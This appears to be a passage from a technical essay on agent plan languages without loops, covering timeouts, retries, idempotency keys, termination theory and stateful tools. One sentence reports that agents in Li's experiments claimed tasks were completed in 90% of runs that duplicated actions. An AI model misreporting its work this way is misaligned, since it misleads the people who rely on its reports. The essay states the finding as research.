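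The new tool also computes a different function. If `find_invoice` needs 40 seconds to search an old archive, a limit of 30 seconds makes it return `"timeout"` even though the invoice exists. The billing plan from the beginning has no branch for this answer. If `check_payment` times out on an overdue invoice, the status is not `"overdue"`, so the plan finishes with "nothing to do", which is wrong but looks like a correct result, and the customer gets no reminder.

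A longer time limit reduces such errors, but no computable limit removes them all for a universal tool. If a program could compute from p and x how long to wait for any answer p would ever give on x, we could solve the halting problem by running p on x for that long.

A timeout also makes the answer depend on how fast the tool runs. The same query about the same data may succeed in the evening and time out on a busy morning. A step limit avoids this, because a deterministic tool with a fixed limit always stops at the same point for the same input.

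Timeouts are hardest to handle when the tool was supposed to change something. If `send_reminder` times out, the request may have failed before any reminder went out, it may still be running, or the reminder may have gone out without yet appearing in the mail records. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) distinguish these cases in *RetryBench* and consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect, or if the service guarantees that repeating the request cannot cause a second effect.

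Checking the records before a retry does not always prevent a duplicate. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing a lost request with a delayed one. Suppose an agent always completes its task within an hour if the original request was lost. It must then resend the request within that hour. If the original was only delayed and takes effect after two hours, the agent sees the same thing until then as if it had been lost, so it resends the request and the customer gets two reminders. An agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before it checks.

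Li measured the problem across 25,930 runs of nine language models in a simulator with six services. The frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, so that a check could reveal what had happened, and in 56% when the request was still on its way. Li also tested software that forced agents to wait before checking. With a constant delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait did so in only 84%.

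A better solution is an idempotency key, a string that identifies a request so that the service executes it at most once. When Li let every action accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. A plan can fix the key in advance:

```
key = call("new_key")
r = call("send_reminder", customer, invoice, key)
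if r == "timeout":
    r = call("send_reminder", customer, invoice, key)
return r
```

A reviewer can see that both attempts use the same key. An agent that decides what to do only after the timeout may choose badly. When Liu and colleagues showed the model GPT-5.6 Luna an invalid extra key labeled "Candidate recovery key", it retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases, compared with 39 when the label was "Alternative key string".

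### Retries

Suppose each attempt at a call succeeds with probability p > 0, independently of the others. The first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows, so unlimited retries eventually succeed with probability 1. The average number of attempts is 1/p, which is the sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ..., where each term is the probability that another attempt is necessary.

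But no fixed number of attempts is always enough. With p = 0.9, a call needs about 1.1 attempts on average, but the first three attempts all fail in one call out of 1,000. If a plan makes 20 such calls with up to three attempts each, at least one call fails all three in about one run in 50. A loop-free plan can write out three attempts, as the reminder plan does with two, and it needs a branch in case they all fail. Unlimited retries require a loop, either in the plan or in a tool.

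A plan that finishes with probability 1 can still take infinitely long on average. Kaminski and Katoen treat finishing with probability 1 and having a finite average running time as separate properties of programs that make random choices. A common retry policy can have the first property without the second. Suppose p is one half and the plan waits one second after the first failure, then doubles the wait after each later failure. It reaches the kth wait with probability 1/2^k, and that wait lasts 2^(k−1) seconds, so each possible wait adds half a second to the average. There are infinitely many possible waits, so the average is infinite. Capping each wait at, say, one minute makes it finite.

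These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If a server is down for the day, a hundred attempts in a minute are little better than one. A deterministic tool that hangs on some input will hang on it every time, so p is zero and retrying is useless.

Retrying a call to a tool that changes something can do damage even when the retry succeeds. In Li's experiments, adding software that automatically repeated failed calls reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72% to 50%.

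### Is guaranteed termination worth having?

A program that always finishes may still take longer than anyone can wait. In *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, matklad (2024) argues that in practice a program that never ends is no different from one that ends after a billion years. Removing general loops from a language doesn't prevent billion-year runs, and a step counter can prevent endless ones in any language.

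Plans with `for` show how serious this is. Suppose a tool `double` returns a list repeated twice:

```
big = items
for i in items:
    big = call("double", big)
for j in big:
    r = call("check", j)
return "done"
```

If `items` has 30 entries, `big` ends up with 30 × 2^30 entries, about 32 billion. At a thousandth of a second per check, the second loop takes just over a year. With 60 entries it would take about two billion years, if a computer could store the list. The plan satisfies the termination theorem in both cases.

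Designers of total languages don't dispute this. Gabriella Gonzalez created Dhall, a language for configuration files in which evaluation always ends. The announcement on Haskell for All (2016) warned that users could write a Dhall file that takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, but added that they were "much less likely to do so by accident". In Haskell for All's *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), Gonzalez concedes that termination by itself guarantees little safety. The post defends termination mainly because achieving it requires a language without general recursion or arbitrary side effects, and a type system without loopholes. Gonzalez also admits that the phrase "not Turing-complete" serves partly to signal shared values to a particular group of programmers.

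Agent software offers some support for the point about accidents. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 code repositories for loops that could repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. One of these loops keeps calling a model as long as each reply contains a request for another web search. It can run forever even if every call returns. The common agent frameworks let developers limit such loops, but developers can leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place. The 47 projects are under 1% of the repositories, though the search covered only loops visible in source code. A loop-free plan language prevents this kind of mistake in the plan itself.

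Turner's case for total languages, which does not depend on speed, is that ordinary algebra works in them and an implementation can evaluate expressions in any order without affecting the result. For example, e − e should equal 0 for any whole-number expression e, but this fails if evaluating e might never end. Likewise, an optimizer can delete a call whose answer the plan never uses if the tool is total and has no side effects. If the tool might hang, deleting the call could turn a plan that never finishes into one that does.

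matklad's objection is strong against plans with nested lists, and much weaker against loop-free ones. matklad accepts two ways to guarantee a reasonable running time: cut the program off after a set number of steps, or make its work obviously proportional to the size of its input. A loop-free plan does even less work of its own than the second option allows, since it runs each line at most once. Nearly all the delay comes from tools, and timeouts limit that. Twenty calls with a limit of 30 seconds each take at most ten minutes, whatever they cost in money. A plan with `for` needs a limit on the length of each list as well.

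A step counter also guarantees that an ordinary program stops, but it may stop the program anywhere, perhaps after the program has charged a customer and before it has recorded the payment. A loop-free plan with a timeout on each call always reaches one of its `return` lines, and its author can decide in advance what happens after each timeout.

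## Can a tool supply the loops that the plan language forbids?

A plan without loops can still repeat some of its own lines by passing them to a callback tool, which takes a piece of a plan as an argument and runs it, possibly many times. The termination theorem doesn't apply to such tools, because it covers only tools that take and return plain data. Some callback tools let plans compute much more and still guarantee that they terminate, but others remove that guarantee.

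The small language needs a way to name the piece of a plan. A block is a group of lines with a name, inputs and its own `return`:

```
def status(i):
    s = call("check_payment", i)
    return s

return call("map", status, invoices)
```

A block can read the variables of the surrounding plan but cannot change them. It can refer only to blocks earlier in the text, so it cannot refer to itself, and the language still has no recursion.

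### Map, fold and iterate

The tool `map` runs a block on each item of a finished list and returns the list of results. No run can use the result of another, so they could all happen at the same time. The loop in *SPA*'s plan language has the same limit, because a variable assigned inside the loop body goes out of scope when the iteration ends. With maps nested d deep over lists of at most n items, the innermost block runs at most n^d times.

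The tool `fold` passes a running value from each round to the next:

```
def add_price(total, i):
    p = call("price", i)
    t = call("add", total, p)
    return t

return call("fold", add_price, "0", invoices)
```

The `for` loop that doubled a list each round was a fold in this sense. Its output grew exponentially, whereas `map` returns exactly one result per item.

The tool `iterate` needs no list. The call `iterate(f, n, x)` applies the block f to x, then to the result, and so on, n times in all. A fold over a list of n items does the same if its block ignores the items.

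No loop-free plan whose only tool is `succ` can add every pair of numbers. With `iterate` as well, a short plan adds x and y by starting at x and adding one y times:

```
def inc(t):
    u = call("succ", t)
    return u

return call("iterate", inc, y, x)
```

Multiplication repeats this addition. The plan below keeps `inc` and starts from zero, then adds x to the running total y times:

```
def add_x(t):
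    u = call("iterate", inc, x, t)
    return u

return call("iterate", add_x, y, "0")
```

Similarly, `iterate(inc, t, t)` doubles t, and starting from 1 and repeating this x times gives 2^x. A loop-free plan cannot compute 2^x, even with tools for addition and multiplication. The plan with `iterate` makes 2^x − 1 calls to `succ`, which is more than a trillion when x is 40.

All these plans finish if every ordinary tool call returns. `iterate` receives n before the first round, and the block cannot change n. A block can use only earlier blocks, so the argument that nested `for` loops finish applies here too, however deep the nesting.

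### LOOP programs

Meyer and Ritchie analyzed this kind of repetition in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967). Their LOOP language works on registers that hold whole numbers of any size. It has five instructions: copy one register to another, add one to a register, set a register to zero, `LOOP X` and `END`. The value of X on entry sets how many times the lines between `LOOP X` and `END` run, even if those lines change X. The program `LOOP X; X = X + 1; END` therefore doubles X instead of running forever.

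A plan with `succ` and `iterate` can imitate a LOOP program line by line if blocks can take and return several values, one for each register. For example, this plan subtracts one from n:

```
def shift(old, new):
    next = call("succ", new)
    return new, next

p, q = call("iterate", shift, n, "0", "0")
return p
```

The pair of values is (0, 1) after one round, (1, 2) after two and (n − 1, n) after n rounds. If n is 0, the plan returns 0.

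Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. This class contains zero, "add one" and the functions that return one of their inputs. Every other function in the class is built from these by substitution and by a rule that defines f(x, 0) as g(x) and f(x, y + 1) as h(x, y, f(x, y)), where g and h are already in the class. Plans that use `succ` and `iterate` on numbers compute the same functions. These include almost every function in ordinary arithmetic, such as the one that returns the xth prime number.

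The depth of loop nesting limits how fast a function can grow. Let f₁(x) be 2x, f₂(x) be 2^x and f₃(x) be a tower of x twos, 2^(2^(...)). Each function in this sequence iterates the one before it. The running time of a program with k instructions and loops nested n deep is at most the result of applying fₙ k times to the largest input.

LOOP programs with two levels of nesting compute the elementary functions. These are the functions we can build from subtraction that stops at zero, using substitution and sums and products over a range. They are also exactly the functions that some LOOP program computes in a number of steps bounded by a tower of twos of fixed height, with the largest input at the top. Any program with deeper loops that stays within such a bound has an equivalent with two levels. The new program first computes a number T large enough to cover every step of the old one, then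 runs an outer loop T times and carries out one instruction of the old program in each round.

A reviewer can thus read a time limit from the program's text, but the limit may be useless. Meyer and Ritchie remarked that if a program really needed a bound like f₇, its run on any input above two would outlast the Milky Way. The limit may also be far above the actual running time, for instance when a program sets X to zero just before `LOOP X`. Meyer and Ritchie proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program with loops nested three or more levels deep stays within the kind of bound that holds for one level fewer.

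### Iterating over functions

`iterate` becomes stronger if the value it passes from round to round can itself be a block. The standard example is a function A of two numbers, m and n, that Wilhelm Ackermann studied in the 1920s, here in a later, simpler form. Each choice of m gives a function Aₘ of n alone:

- A₀ adds one to its input.
- Aₘ₊₁(0) is the same as Aₘ(1).
- For n above 0, we get Aₘ₊₁(n) by applying Aₘ to Aₘ₊₁(n − 1).

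By the second rule, Aₘ₊₁(0) comes from applying Aₘ once to 1. By the third, each increase of n by one applies Aₘ once more. So Aₘ₊₁(n) is the result of applying Aₘ to 1 a total of n + 1 times. *The Ackermann-Péter Function in Gödel's T* (2023) derives the function in much the same way. As a plan, it needs one block that turns Aₘ into Aₘ₊₁:

```
def next_level(f):
    def g(n):
        k = call("succ", n)
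        r = call("iterate", f, k, "1")
        return r
    return g

a = call("iterate", next_level, m, inc)
return call("iterate", a, "1", n)
```

The first call in the main plan starts with `inc`, which is A₀, and moves up m levels. The last line applies the resulting function once to n. A₁(n) is n + 2, A₂(n) is 2n + 3 and A₃(n) is 2^(n+3) − 3. A₄(2) already has 19,729 digits.

No LOOP program computes this function, because each has a fixed nesting depth and A eventually outgrows every function computable at that depth. In the plan, m sets the depth during the run, so a reviewer can no longer find it by counting nested calls in the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Recursive Functions* describes how David Hilbert used an example of this kind to show that recursion over functions goes beyond ordinary recursion. Fold gains power in the same way. Hutton (1999),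 in *A Tutorial on the Universality and Expressiveness of Fold*, emphasizes that fold can express more than one might expect once programs can use tuples and pass functions as values.

Plans of this kind correspond to System T, a language that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1958 to study the consistency of arithmetic. Every program in System T terminates, but this depends on its types. Without types, a plan can run forever by giving a block to itself:

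```
def again(f):
    r = call("iterate", f, "1", f)
    return r

return call("iterate", again, "1", again)
```

Each call to `iterate` specifies only one round, which runs `again` on `again` and so makes the same call once more. The plan has no loop, no block that refers to itself by name, and no tool that hangs on its own.

System T excludes this plan because `again` has no type. The type of a function contains the type of its argument as a proper part, so no function can accept an argument of its own type. The textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* outlines a termination proof that relies on types. In this proof, a number expression is good if its computation finishes, and a function is good if it gives a good result for every good argument. The proof then shows, for each way of building a typed program, that the resulting program is good.

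The chapter also shows that, because of this guarantee, System T cannot express its own interpreter. If it could, some System T program would take the code number of any program, run that program on that same number and add one to the result. Given its own code number, this program would have to return a result one greater than itself, which is impossible.

Self-application can also be useful. JSONata, a language for querying JSON data that does not require types, can use a form of it called the Y-combinator to compute factorials recursively without naming any function, as its documentation page *Programming constructs* shows. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long documents built around the same idea, but with a rule that makes it terminate. The system splits a text into k parts, keeps splitting until each part is short enough, calls a language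 model on every piece and combines the answers. If k is 2 and the limit is 10,000 tokens per piece, a text of 100,000 tokens is halved four times, so the system makes 16 model calls on the pieces and one at the start to identify the type of task.

The proof assumes that every operator and every model call returns, and that splitting always makes the text smaller. In 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, the restricted system beat one in which the model writes its own control code. This is some evidence that agents lose little without arbitrary loops on such tasks, though other tasks may need operators that the library lacks.

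### Repeat-until

The tool `repeat_until` takes a block that does one step and a block that tests whether to stop. This plan uses it to run any Turing machine:

```
def advance(c):
    d = call("step", c)
    return d

def finished(c):
    a = call("is_final", c)
    return a

return call("repeat_until", advance, finished, start)
```

The string `start` describes the machine, its state and its tape. The tool `step` carries out one move, and `is_final` checks whether the machine has halted. Both always return, and neither contains an interpreter's main loop, but one call to `repeat_until` lets plans compute every computable function. Plans are then no longer guaranteed to terminate, because the machine may never halt even though every step finishes.

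Limiting the number of rounds restores the guarantee and turns `repeat_until` into `iterate` with an early exit. The plan then needs a branch for runs that reach the limit. The table applies when `succ` is the plan's only other tool and blocks can take and return several values.

| Callback tool | What determines the number of rounds | What the plan can compute | Does it always finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
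| `map` | The length of the list | For each item, what a loop-free plan can compute | Yes |
| `iterate` on numbers | A number set before the first round | The primitive recursive functions | Yes |
| `iterate` on typed functions | A number set before the first round | The functions of System T, including Ackermann's | Yes |
| `repeat_until` | A test after each round | All computable functions | No |

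### Code inside a string

A designer could forbid blocks as arguments, as *SPA* does. Its plans can pass tools only data, and they cannot include functions, arithmetic or templates in an argument. But data includes strings, and a string can contain a program:

```
return call("query", "WITH RECURSIVE t(n) AS (SELECT 1 UNION ALL SELECT n FROM t) SELECT count(*) FROM t")
```

This plan sends a database one SQL query, which never finishes. Hirn and Grust, in *A Fix for the Fixation on Fixpoints*, explain `WITH RECURSIVE` as a loop. The database runs the part before `UNION ALL` once, then repeatedly runs the part after it on the rows from the previous round, until a round produces no rows. Here every round produces the same row. Without the word `ALL`, the database would discard the duplicate, stop and return 1.

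A tool's declared type doesn't show whether the tool can supply the loops that the plan language forbids. In Liu's formal language for agents, tools typically take a string and return a string, because language models read and write text. A tool that converts a name to capitals therefore has the same type as one that runs SQL.

SQL can express every computable function. Hirn and Grust date this to the SQL:1999 standard, which introduced recursive queries. Andrew Gierth demonstrates it on the PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* page with a single query that implements a cyclic tag system. Such systems are simple but can simulate any Turing machine. A system starts with a string of bits and a list of replacement strings that it uses in rotation. Each round removes the first bit and, if that bit was 1, appends the current replacement. With the replacements 110, 01 and 0000, the string 1 becomes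 110, then 1001, then 0010000.

Other languages for querying and transforming data are Turing-complete too. *A Proof of the Turing-completeness of XSLT and XQuery* (Kepser, 2002) shows that two XML languages, XQuery and the template-based XSLT, can express the µ-recursive functions. These extend the primitive recursive functions with an unbounded search for the smallest number that passes a test. JSONata's documentation describes it as Turing-complete. A host program passes JSONata an expression as a plain string, and JSONata has settings to protect a server from expressions that run longer than expected.

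According to *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (2024), SQL needs both recursion and arithmetic or aggregation to simulate Turing machines. A fragment called positive recursive SQL, which allows only equality conditions, always terminates. The paper also defines a core version of GQL, a standard language for querying graphs, and proves that it cannot express whether a path's length is a power of two, although positive recursive SQL can. Full-featured languages have workarounds for such gaps, but *A Compositional Language for Property Graphs* (2026) notes that these can involve building exponentially many paths.

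A tool that accepts only a fragment of SQL in which every query terminates would therefore be safe in this respect, but it must parse each query to enforce that limit. Searching for `WITH RECURSIVE` is not enough. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Turing Machine (recursive SQL function)* builds a Turing machine without that clause, using a stored SQL function that calls itself.

The program may not even appear in the plan:

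```
q = call("write_query", question)
return call("query", q)
```

If `write_query` is a language model, it writes the SQL only when the plan runs. Someone reviewing the plan beforehand can see that it will run a query, but can't read the query.

### Loops supplied from outside

A loop can also be outside the plan, in the software that runs the plan. McBride worked out this arrangement in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* (2015), using Agda, a language whose checker accepts only total programs.

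The construction starts with trees whose leaves hold finished results. Each internal node holds a request and a function that gives the rest of the tree for each possible response. A plan's call tree has the same form, but the requests in McBride's trees are recursive calls.

A recursive definition then becomes a total function that takes an input and returns a tree for one round. For example, take f(0) = 0 and f(n + 1) = 1 + f(f(n)), a roundabout way to return n unchanged. The tree for n + 1 requests f(n) and receives an answer a. It then requests f(a), receives b and ends with b + 1. Agda's checker rejects the direct definition because it cannot tell from the definition's form that the call f(f(n)) is safe. It accepts the function that returns the tree, because that function makes no recursive calls and only describes them.

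McBride describes any Turing machine in the same way. Written as a plan, with `request` for a recursive call, one round looks like this:

```
done = call("is_final", state)
if done == "yes":
    return state
else:
    next = call("step", state)
    return call("request", next)
```

The plan either returns a final state or requests the result for the next state, `next`. A separate program, the handler, processes the request. If the handler runs the plan again on `next` and repeats this as often as necessary, the plan and the handler together can compute every computable function.

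One of McBride's handlers has a fixed supply of fuel. With n units, it serves up to n successive requests from this plan. It always finishes, but it returns no answer if there is still no result after n requests. More fuel can turn a missing answer into a result, but it never changes a result that less fuel already gave.

Another handler, based on work by Venanzio Capretta, returns either the result or a paused computation that the caller can resume. The pauses may go on forever, but the caller regains control after every step and can stop. McBride also uses a method by Ana Bove and Capretta to describe the inputs on which the chain of requests ends. If a programmer proves that it ends on every input, the function is total and needs neither fuel nor pauses.

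In each case, the plan guarantees that every round ends with a result or a request. The number of rounds, and whether an answer ever comes, depend on the handler and on any proof about the chain of requests. McBride concludes that total and partial languages can do the same things and differ only "in what you can promise".

Agent software often has this structure. In the system that Roy and colleagues used for comparison, the model writes a piece of code, the surrounding software runs it and appends the output to the history, and this repeats until the code marks an answer as final. Even if no piece of code contained a loop, the process could run forever. A saved plan that calls itself, or a schedule that reruns a plan over stored data, can create the same kind of loop.

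### A rule for reviewers

A reviewer should check whether each tool runs code that its input supplies or selects, whatever the tool's declared type. The input can contain a code block, an SQL query, a template or a script, or it can name a stored procedure. A request in plain English also counts if a model behind the tool turns it into a program and runs it.

As with totality, no program can determine for every tool, from its source code, whether it can act as an interpreter, because a tool may start doing so only after some other program halts. The reviewer usually has to rely on documentation, the tool's developers or a sandbox that prevents the tool from starting an interpreter.

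If the tool does run code, a narrower tool can often replace it. Instead of `query`, the plan could call `unpaid_invoices` with a customer's name. The database inserts the name into a fixed query as a value and never reads it as SQL, so a reviewer can examine that query once for all plans. If users need to ask arbitrary questions, the tool can enforce a time limit or accept only a language whose programs always terminate, though those programs could still run for a very long time.

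## What changes when a tool remembers earlier calls?

A tool that remembers earlier calls can return a different result each time it gets the same input. Some shortcuts that are safe with an oracle, such as reusing an earlier result, can then change what the plan does.

Most useful tools have this kind of memory. Once a customer pays, `check_payment` returns "paid" for an invoice that was "overdue" a minute earlier. We can still describe a stateful tool as a function if we include its state, meaning everything it has stored, in the input and the output:

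```
T(state, question) = (new state, answer)
```

Suppose the state is an account balance of 100. The question "deposit 50" changes the state to 150 and gets the answer "ok". The question "balance" then gets the answer "150" and leaves the state unchanged. The plan receives only the answers. Wang's agentic oracles have the same form, except that the new state and the answer are random.

If nothing else changes the data, we can rewrite a run so that the tool has no memory and the plan carries the state along:

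```
s1, a = call("T", s0, "deposit 50")
s2, b = call("T", s1, "balance")
```

Two calls with the same question can now return different answers because their first arguments may differ. Tools that share a database share one state. If other people also use the database, their changes happen between the plan's calls and do not appear in the plan's text.

The termination theorem for loop-free plans still holds, because its proof assumes only that each call returns. The call tree also stays the same, since it already has a branch for every answer to every call. But whether a call returns can depend on the state. Suppose `lock` waits until a file is free and then reserves it:

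```
a = call("lock", "ledger")
b = call("lock", "ledger")
c = call("unlock", "ledger")
return "done"
```

The first call to `lock` returns, but the second waits for the `unlock` on the next line, which the plan never reaches. A stateful tool is total only if it returns an answer to every question in every state, so testing each question once in a fresh state doesn't show that the tool is total. `lock` would be total if it returned "busy" instead of waiting.

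### Caching, reordering, parallel calls and retries

An interpreter can save time by storing a tool's answers and reusing them when the same call is repeated. This fails even with a simple tool like `new_key`, which supplies the key that lets a service recognize a repeated request. If the interpreter reuses the first key for a second, unrelated reminder to the same customer, the service treats that reminder as a repeat and doesn't send it.

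*TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, patches it and reads it again. A simple cache returns the old text the second time. The paper's cache reuses an answer only if the entire sequence of earlier calls matches a stored one. This works if the tools are deterministic and nothing else changes the data, because the starting state and the calls so far then determine the current state. Kumar and colleagues used it while training models, where many attempts at a task start from identical copies of an environment. It answered up to 70% of calls and cut the median time per call by a factor of up to 6.9.

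A live exchange rate changes regardless of what the plan does, so an answer like this needs an expiry time rather than a check for matching histories. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that answers to encyclopedia queries may stay valid for weeks, and financial data for only seconds.

Changing the order of calls can also change their results. Suppose an account contains 50 and the bank refuses overdrafts:

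```
a = call("deposit", "50")
b = call("withdraw", "80")
```

In this order, both calls succeed and leave 20 in the account. In the opposite order, the bank refuses the withdrawal and the account ends up with 100. The two lines share no variables, so they look independent to anyone who reads only the plan.

In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts calls early without changing the outcome. It predicts a coding agent's next calls, runs them in private copies of the files and records which version of each file they read. When the agent makes one of these calls, the system uses the early result only if those versions are still current. For example, it discards a syntax check if the agent has edited the file since. It runs calls with irreversible or untraceable effects only when the agent makes them. The system made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 programming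 tasks, and an audit of 4,010 of its checks found no case where it had accepted a wrong result.

Parallel calls can overwrite each other's changes. If two calls add 10 and 20 to a balance of 100, and both read the balance before either writes, the result is 110 or 120 instead of 130. *S-Bus* (2026) defines such a race between agents as two writes based on the same version of the data, with no new read after the first write. Locking the data during each call does not prevent this if reading and writing are separate calls. *Atomix* (2026) points out that such locks leave the data unlocked while an agent plans its write, so the agent may be using old data. One solution is for each write to include the version number of the data it was based on, so the tool can reject the write if that version is out of date.

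*MuninAI* (2026), an agent framework for research groups, lets tools run in parallel unless a flag forbids it. Eleven tools that change state have the flag. The paper argues that if someone forgets the flag on a new tool, the next integration test will reveal a duplicate write or a lost update. That seems optimistic, because a race depends on timing and may not occur during a test.

Stored data also makes the callback tool `map` more powerful. Normally, no run of its block can use another's result. With `get` and `set`, which read and write named strings in a store, the runs can communicate:

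```
def add_price(i):
    p = call("price", i)
    t = call("get", "total")
    u = call("add", t, p)
    r = call("set", "total", u)
    return u

z = call("set", "total", "0")
return call("map", add_price, invoices)
```

If `map` handles the invoices one after another, this plan computes their total, which otherwise requires `fold`. If it handles them in parallel, the total may leave out some prices. The earlier limits on `map` therefore apply only when the block's tools are stateless.

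Retries fail in a similar way. Executing "deposit 50" twice adds 100. An instruction to set the balance to 150 is idempotent, meaning that executing it twice in a row has the same effect as executing it once. But if a customer withdraws 80 between the two executions, the second one erases the withdrawal. Idempotence therefore protects a retry only if nobody else changes the data in the meantime.

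An idempotency key gives better protection, but the choice of key matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the current time period. Two intended deposits of 50 in the same period therefore have the same key, so the second would not go through. A retry in the next period has a new key, so the same deposit could go through twice. A plan avoids both problems if it gets one key for each intended deposit and keeps it in a variable for retries.

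Agents often don't notice these errors. In Li's experiments with failed requests, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

### How much does a tool's memory add?

A stateful tool can add almost nothing to what its caller can compute, or make the caller as powerful as a Turing machine. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze both cases for a finite-state caller, which has a fixed number of internal states. The caller reads its input once from left to right, then sends commands to a tool, with no limit on the number of commands. Any neural network that processes text with a fixed number of bits of memory is a finite-state caller.

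Suppose the tool has a finite set M of possible memory states and finite lists of commands and answers. It may also read the caller's input, one symbol at a time, before the first command. Zubić and colleagues prove that a caller with about log₂|M| extra bits of memory can then do the same work without the tool. For a tool with 1,024 memory states, that is about ten extra bits.

In the proof, the new caller tracks both the old caller's state and the tool's state. Whenever the old caller would send a command, the new one looks up the tool's answer and next memory state in a finite table, then updates both states. There are only finitely many pairs of states, so the new caller is still a finite-state machine.

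One example is a tool with a single bit of memory. The bit starts at 0 and flips each time a 1 appears in the input, so it records whether the number of 1s is odd. The command `query` returns the bit, and `flip` reverses it. A caller with 10 states and this tool can do no more than some caller with 20 states and no tool.

The restriction to finite lists of commands and answers is essential. The universal tool `run` stores nothing between calls, so it has one memory state and log₂ 1 = 0 bits of memory. Yet it can execute any program, because each command may contain a whole program. A one-bit tool could also be too powerful if nothing restricted how it sets its bit at the start, because the bit could record whether the input is a program that halts. Zubić and colleagues warn about both loopholes. We can therefore infer little about what a tool can compute from a promise that it stores only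 a few bytes.

Their second kind of tool has simple commands but unlimited memory. It is a tape of cells, and the caller can read the current cell, write a symbol in it, or move one cell left or right. A finite-state caller can use this tool to imitate any Turing machine. The caller keeps the machine's state in its own memory, reads a cell, looks up the machine's rule for that state and symbol, and sends the commands to write and move.

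The difference is large even for a simple task such as checking whether two n-bit blocks are the same. Without a tool, a caller needs at least 2^n states. If it had fewer, two different first blocks would leave it in the same state, and it could not tell them apart. With the tape, one fixed caller works for every n. Zubić and colleagues describe the basic ingredients of these results as classical. They leave open how much a caller gains from tools such as counters and stacks, which fall between the two extremes.

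All this requires a caller that can loop. A loop-free plan with k calls can read or change at most k cells of the tape. Suppose the tape holds the two blocks, each longer than k bits, and the plan has no other tool. When the blocks are equal, the plan leaves at least one bit of the first block unread. If we change that bit, the plan makes the same calls, gets the same answers and still reports that the blocks are equal. So no single loop-free plan can compare blocks of every length this way.

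### One tool call or many

It matters a great deal whether a neural network with fixed memory can call a tool only once or repeatedly. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Infinity and Beyond*, using state space models. These models compress all their input into a memory of fixed size, whereas the memory of a transformer, the more common type of language model, grows with the length of the text.

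Malach and colleagues prove that a model with fixed memory fails on tasks whose number of possible outputs keeps growing if it can make only one tool call before it answers. In the simplest case, where the model makes no random choices, its memory when it starts to answer determines the whole answer, so a memory with N possible states can lead to at most N answers. Extra reasoning before the answer doesn't help. With unlimited calls to a tape-like tool, fixed-memory models can learn any computable task of this kind from suitable examples, and then solve longer problems than the examples.

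In one experiment, the researchers trained models on worked examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. The tool let a model move pointers along the text and read one symbol at a time. Mamba (a state space model) and an LSTM (an older type of network with fixed memory) then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while a transformer trained the same way failed on longer numbers. When Mamba instead had a calculator it could call once, it solved all the five-digit problems but generalized little or not at all to longer ones. The two Mamba setups differ in the tool as well as the number of calls, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment that the number of calls matters.

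The advantage was smaller on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba models solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles.

The researchers also trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files. They collected about 100,000 examples from each of three agents. One agent printed every file and then wrote all the corrections at once. Another changed up to three files, ran the program again and repeated this until the program worked. The third was an existing coding model that also worked in rounds. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba did much better than the transformer when trained on examples from either agent that worked in rounds, but it failed when trained on examples from the first agent. The bug was always a variable that the program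 failed to pass from one function to another, so the result may not extend to debugging in general.

Loop-free plans have a different weakness, which is that they can make only a limited number of calls. Their memory is not limited, because a variable can hold a string of any length. For example, `call("add", x, y)` works as well for 1,000-digit numbers as for five-digit ones.

### A loop made of separate runs

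A plan can escape its limit on calls by saving its progress for the next run. This plan adds y to x, one step per run, using `get` and `set` as before:

```
line = call("get", "line")
if line == "1":
    y = call("get", "y")
    if y == "0":
        r = call("set", "line", "halt")
    else:
        z = call("pred", y)
        r = call("set", "y", z)
        r = call("set", "line", "2")
    return "continue"
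else:
    if line == "2":
        x = call("get", "x")
        z = call("succ", x)
        r = call("set", "x", z)
        r = call("set", "line", "1")
        return "continue"
    else:
        return "finished"
```

The tool `pred` subtracts one from a number. The store starts with "1" under "line". If x is 3 and y is 2, the first run reduces y to 1, the second raises x to 4, and the next two repeat these two steps. By the fifth run y is 0, so that run stores "halt" and leaves x at 5. Any later run returns "finished". Each run makes at most five calls, but the addition takes 2y + 1 runs.

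The plan simulates a counter machine, with one branch for each line of the machine's program. We can write such a plan for any counter machine, and counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines. So if a scheduler restarts the plan every minute, the series of runs can compute any computable function. The series may also go on forever, although each run finishes after at most five calls. No program can determine in general whether such a series will ever return "finished", since that would solve the halting problem.

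An interruption between two calls can also corrupt the result. Suppose the first run stops after it reduces y to 1 but before it stores "2" as the next line. The next run reduces y again, and the final total is 4 instead of 5. The plan would be safer if it kept the line number and both counters in a single string and updated them with one call to `set`.

### Is interaction more powerful than a Turing machine?

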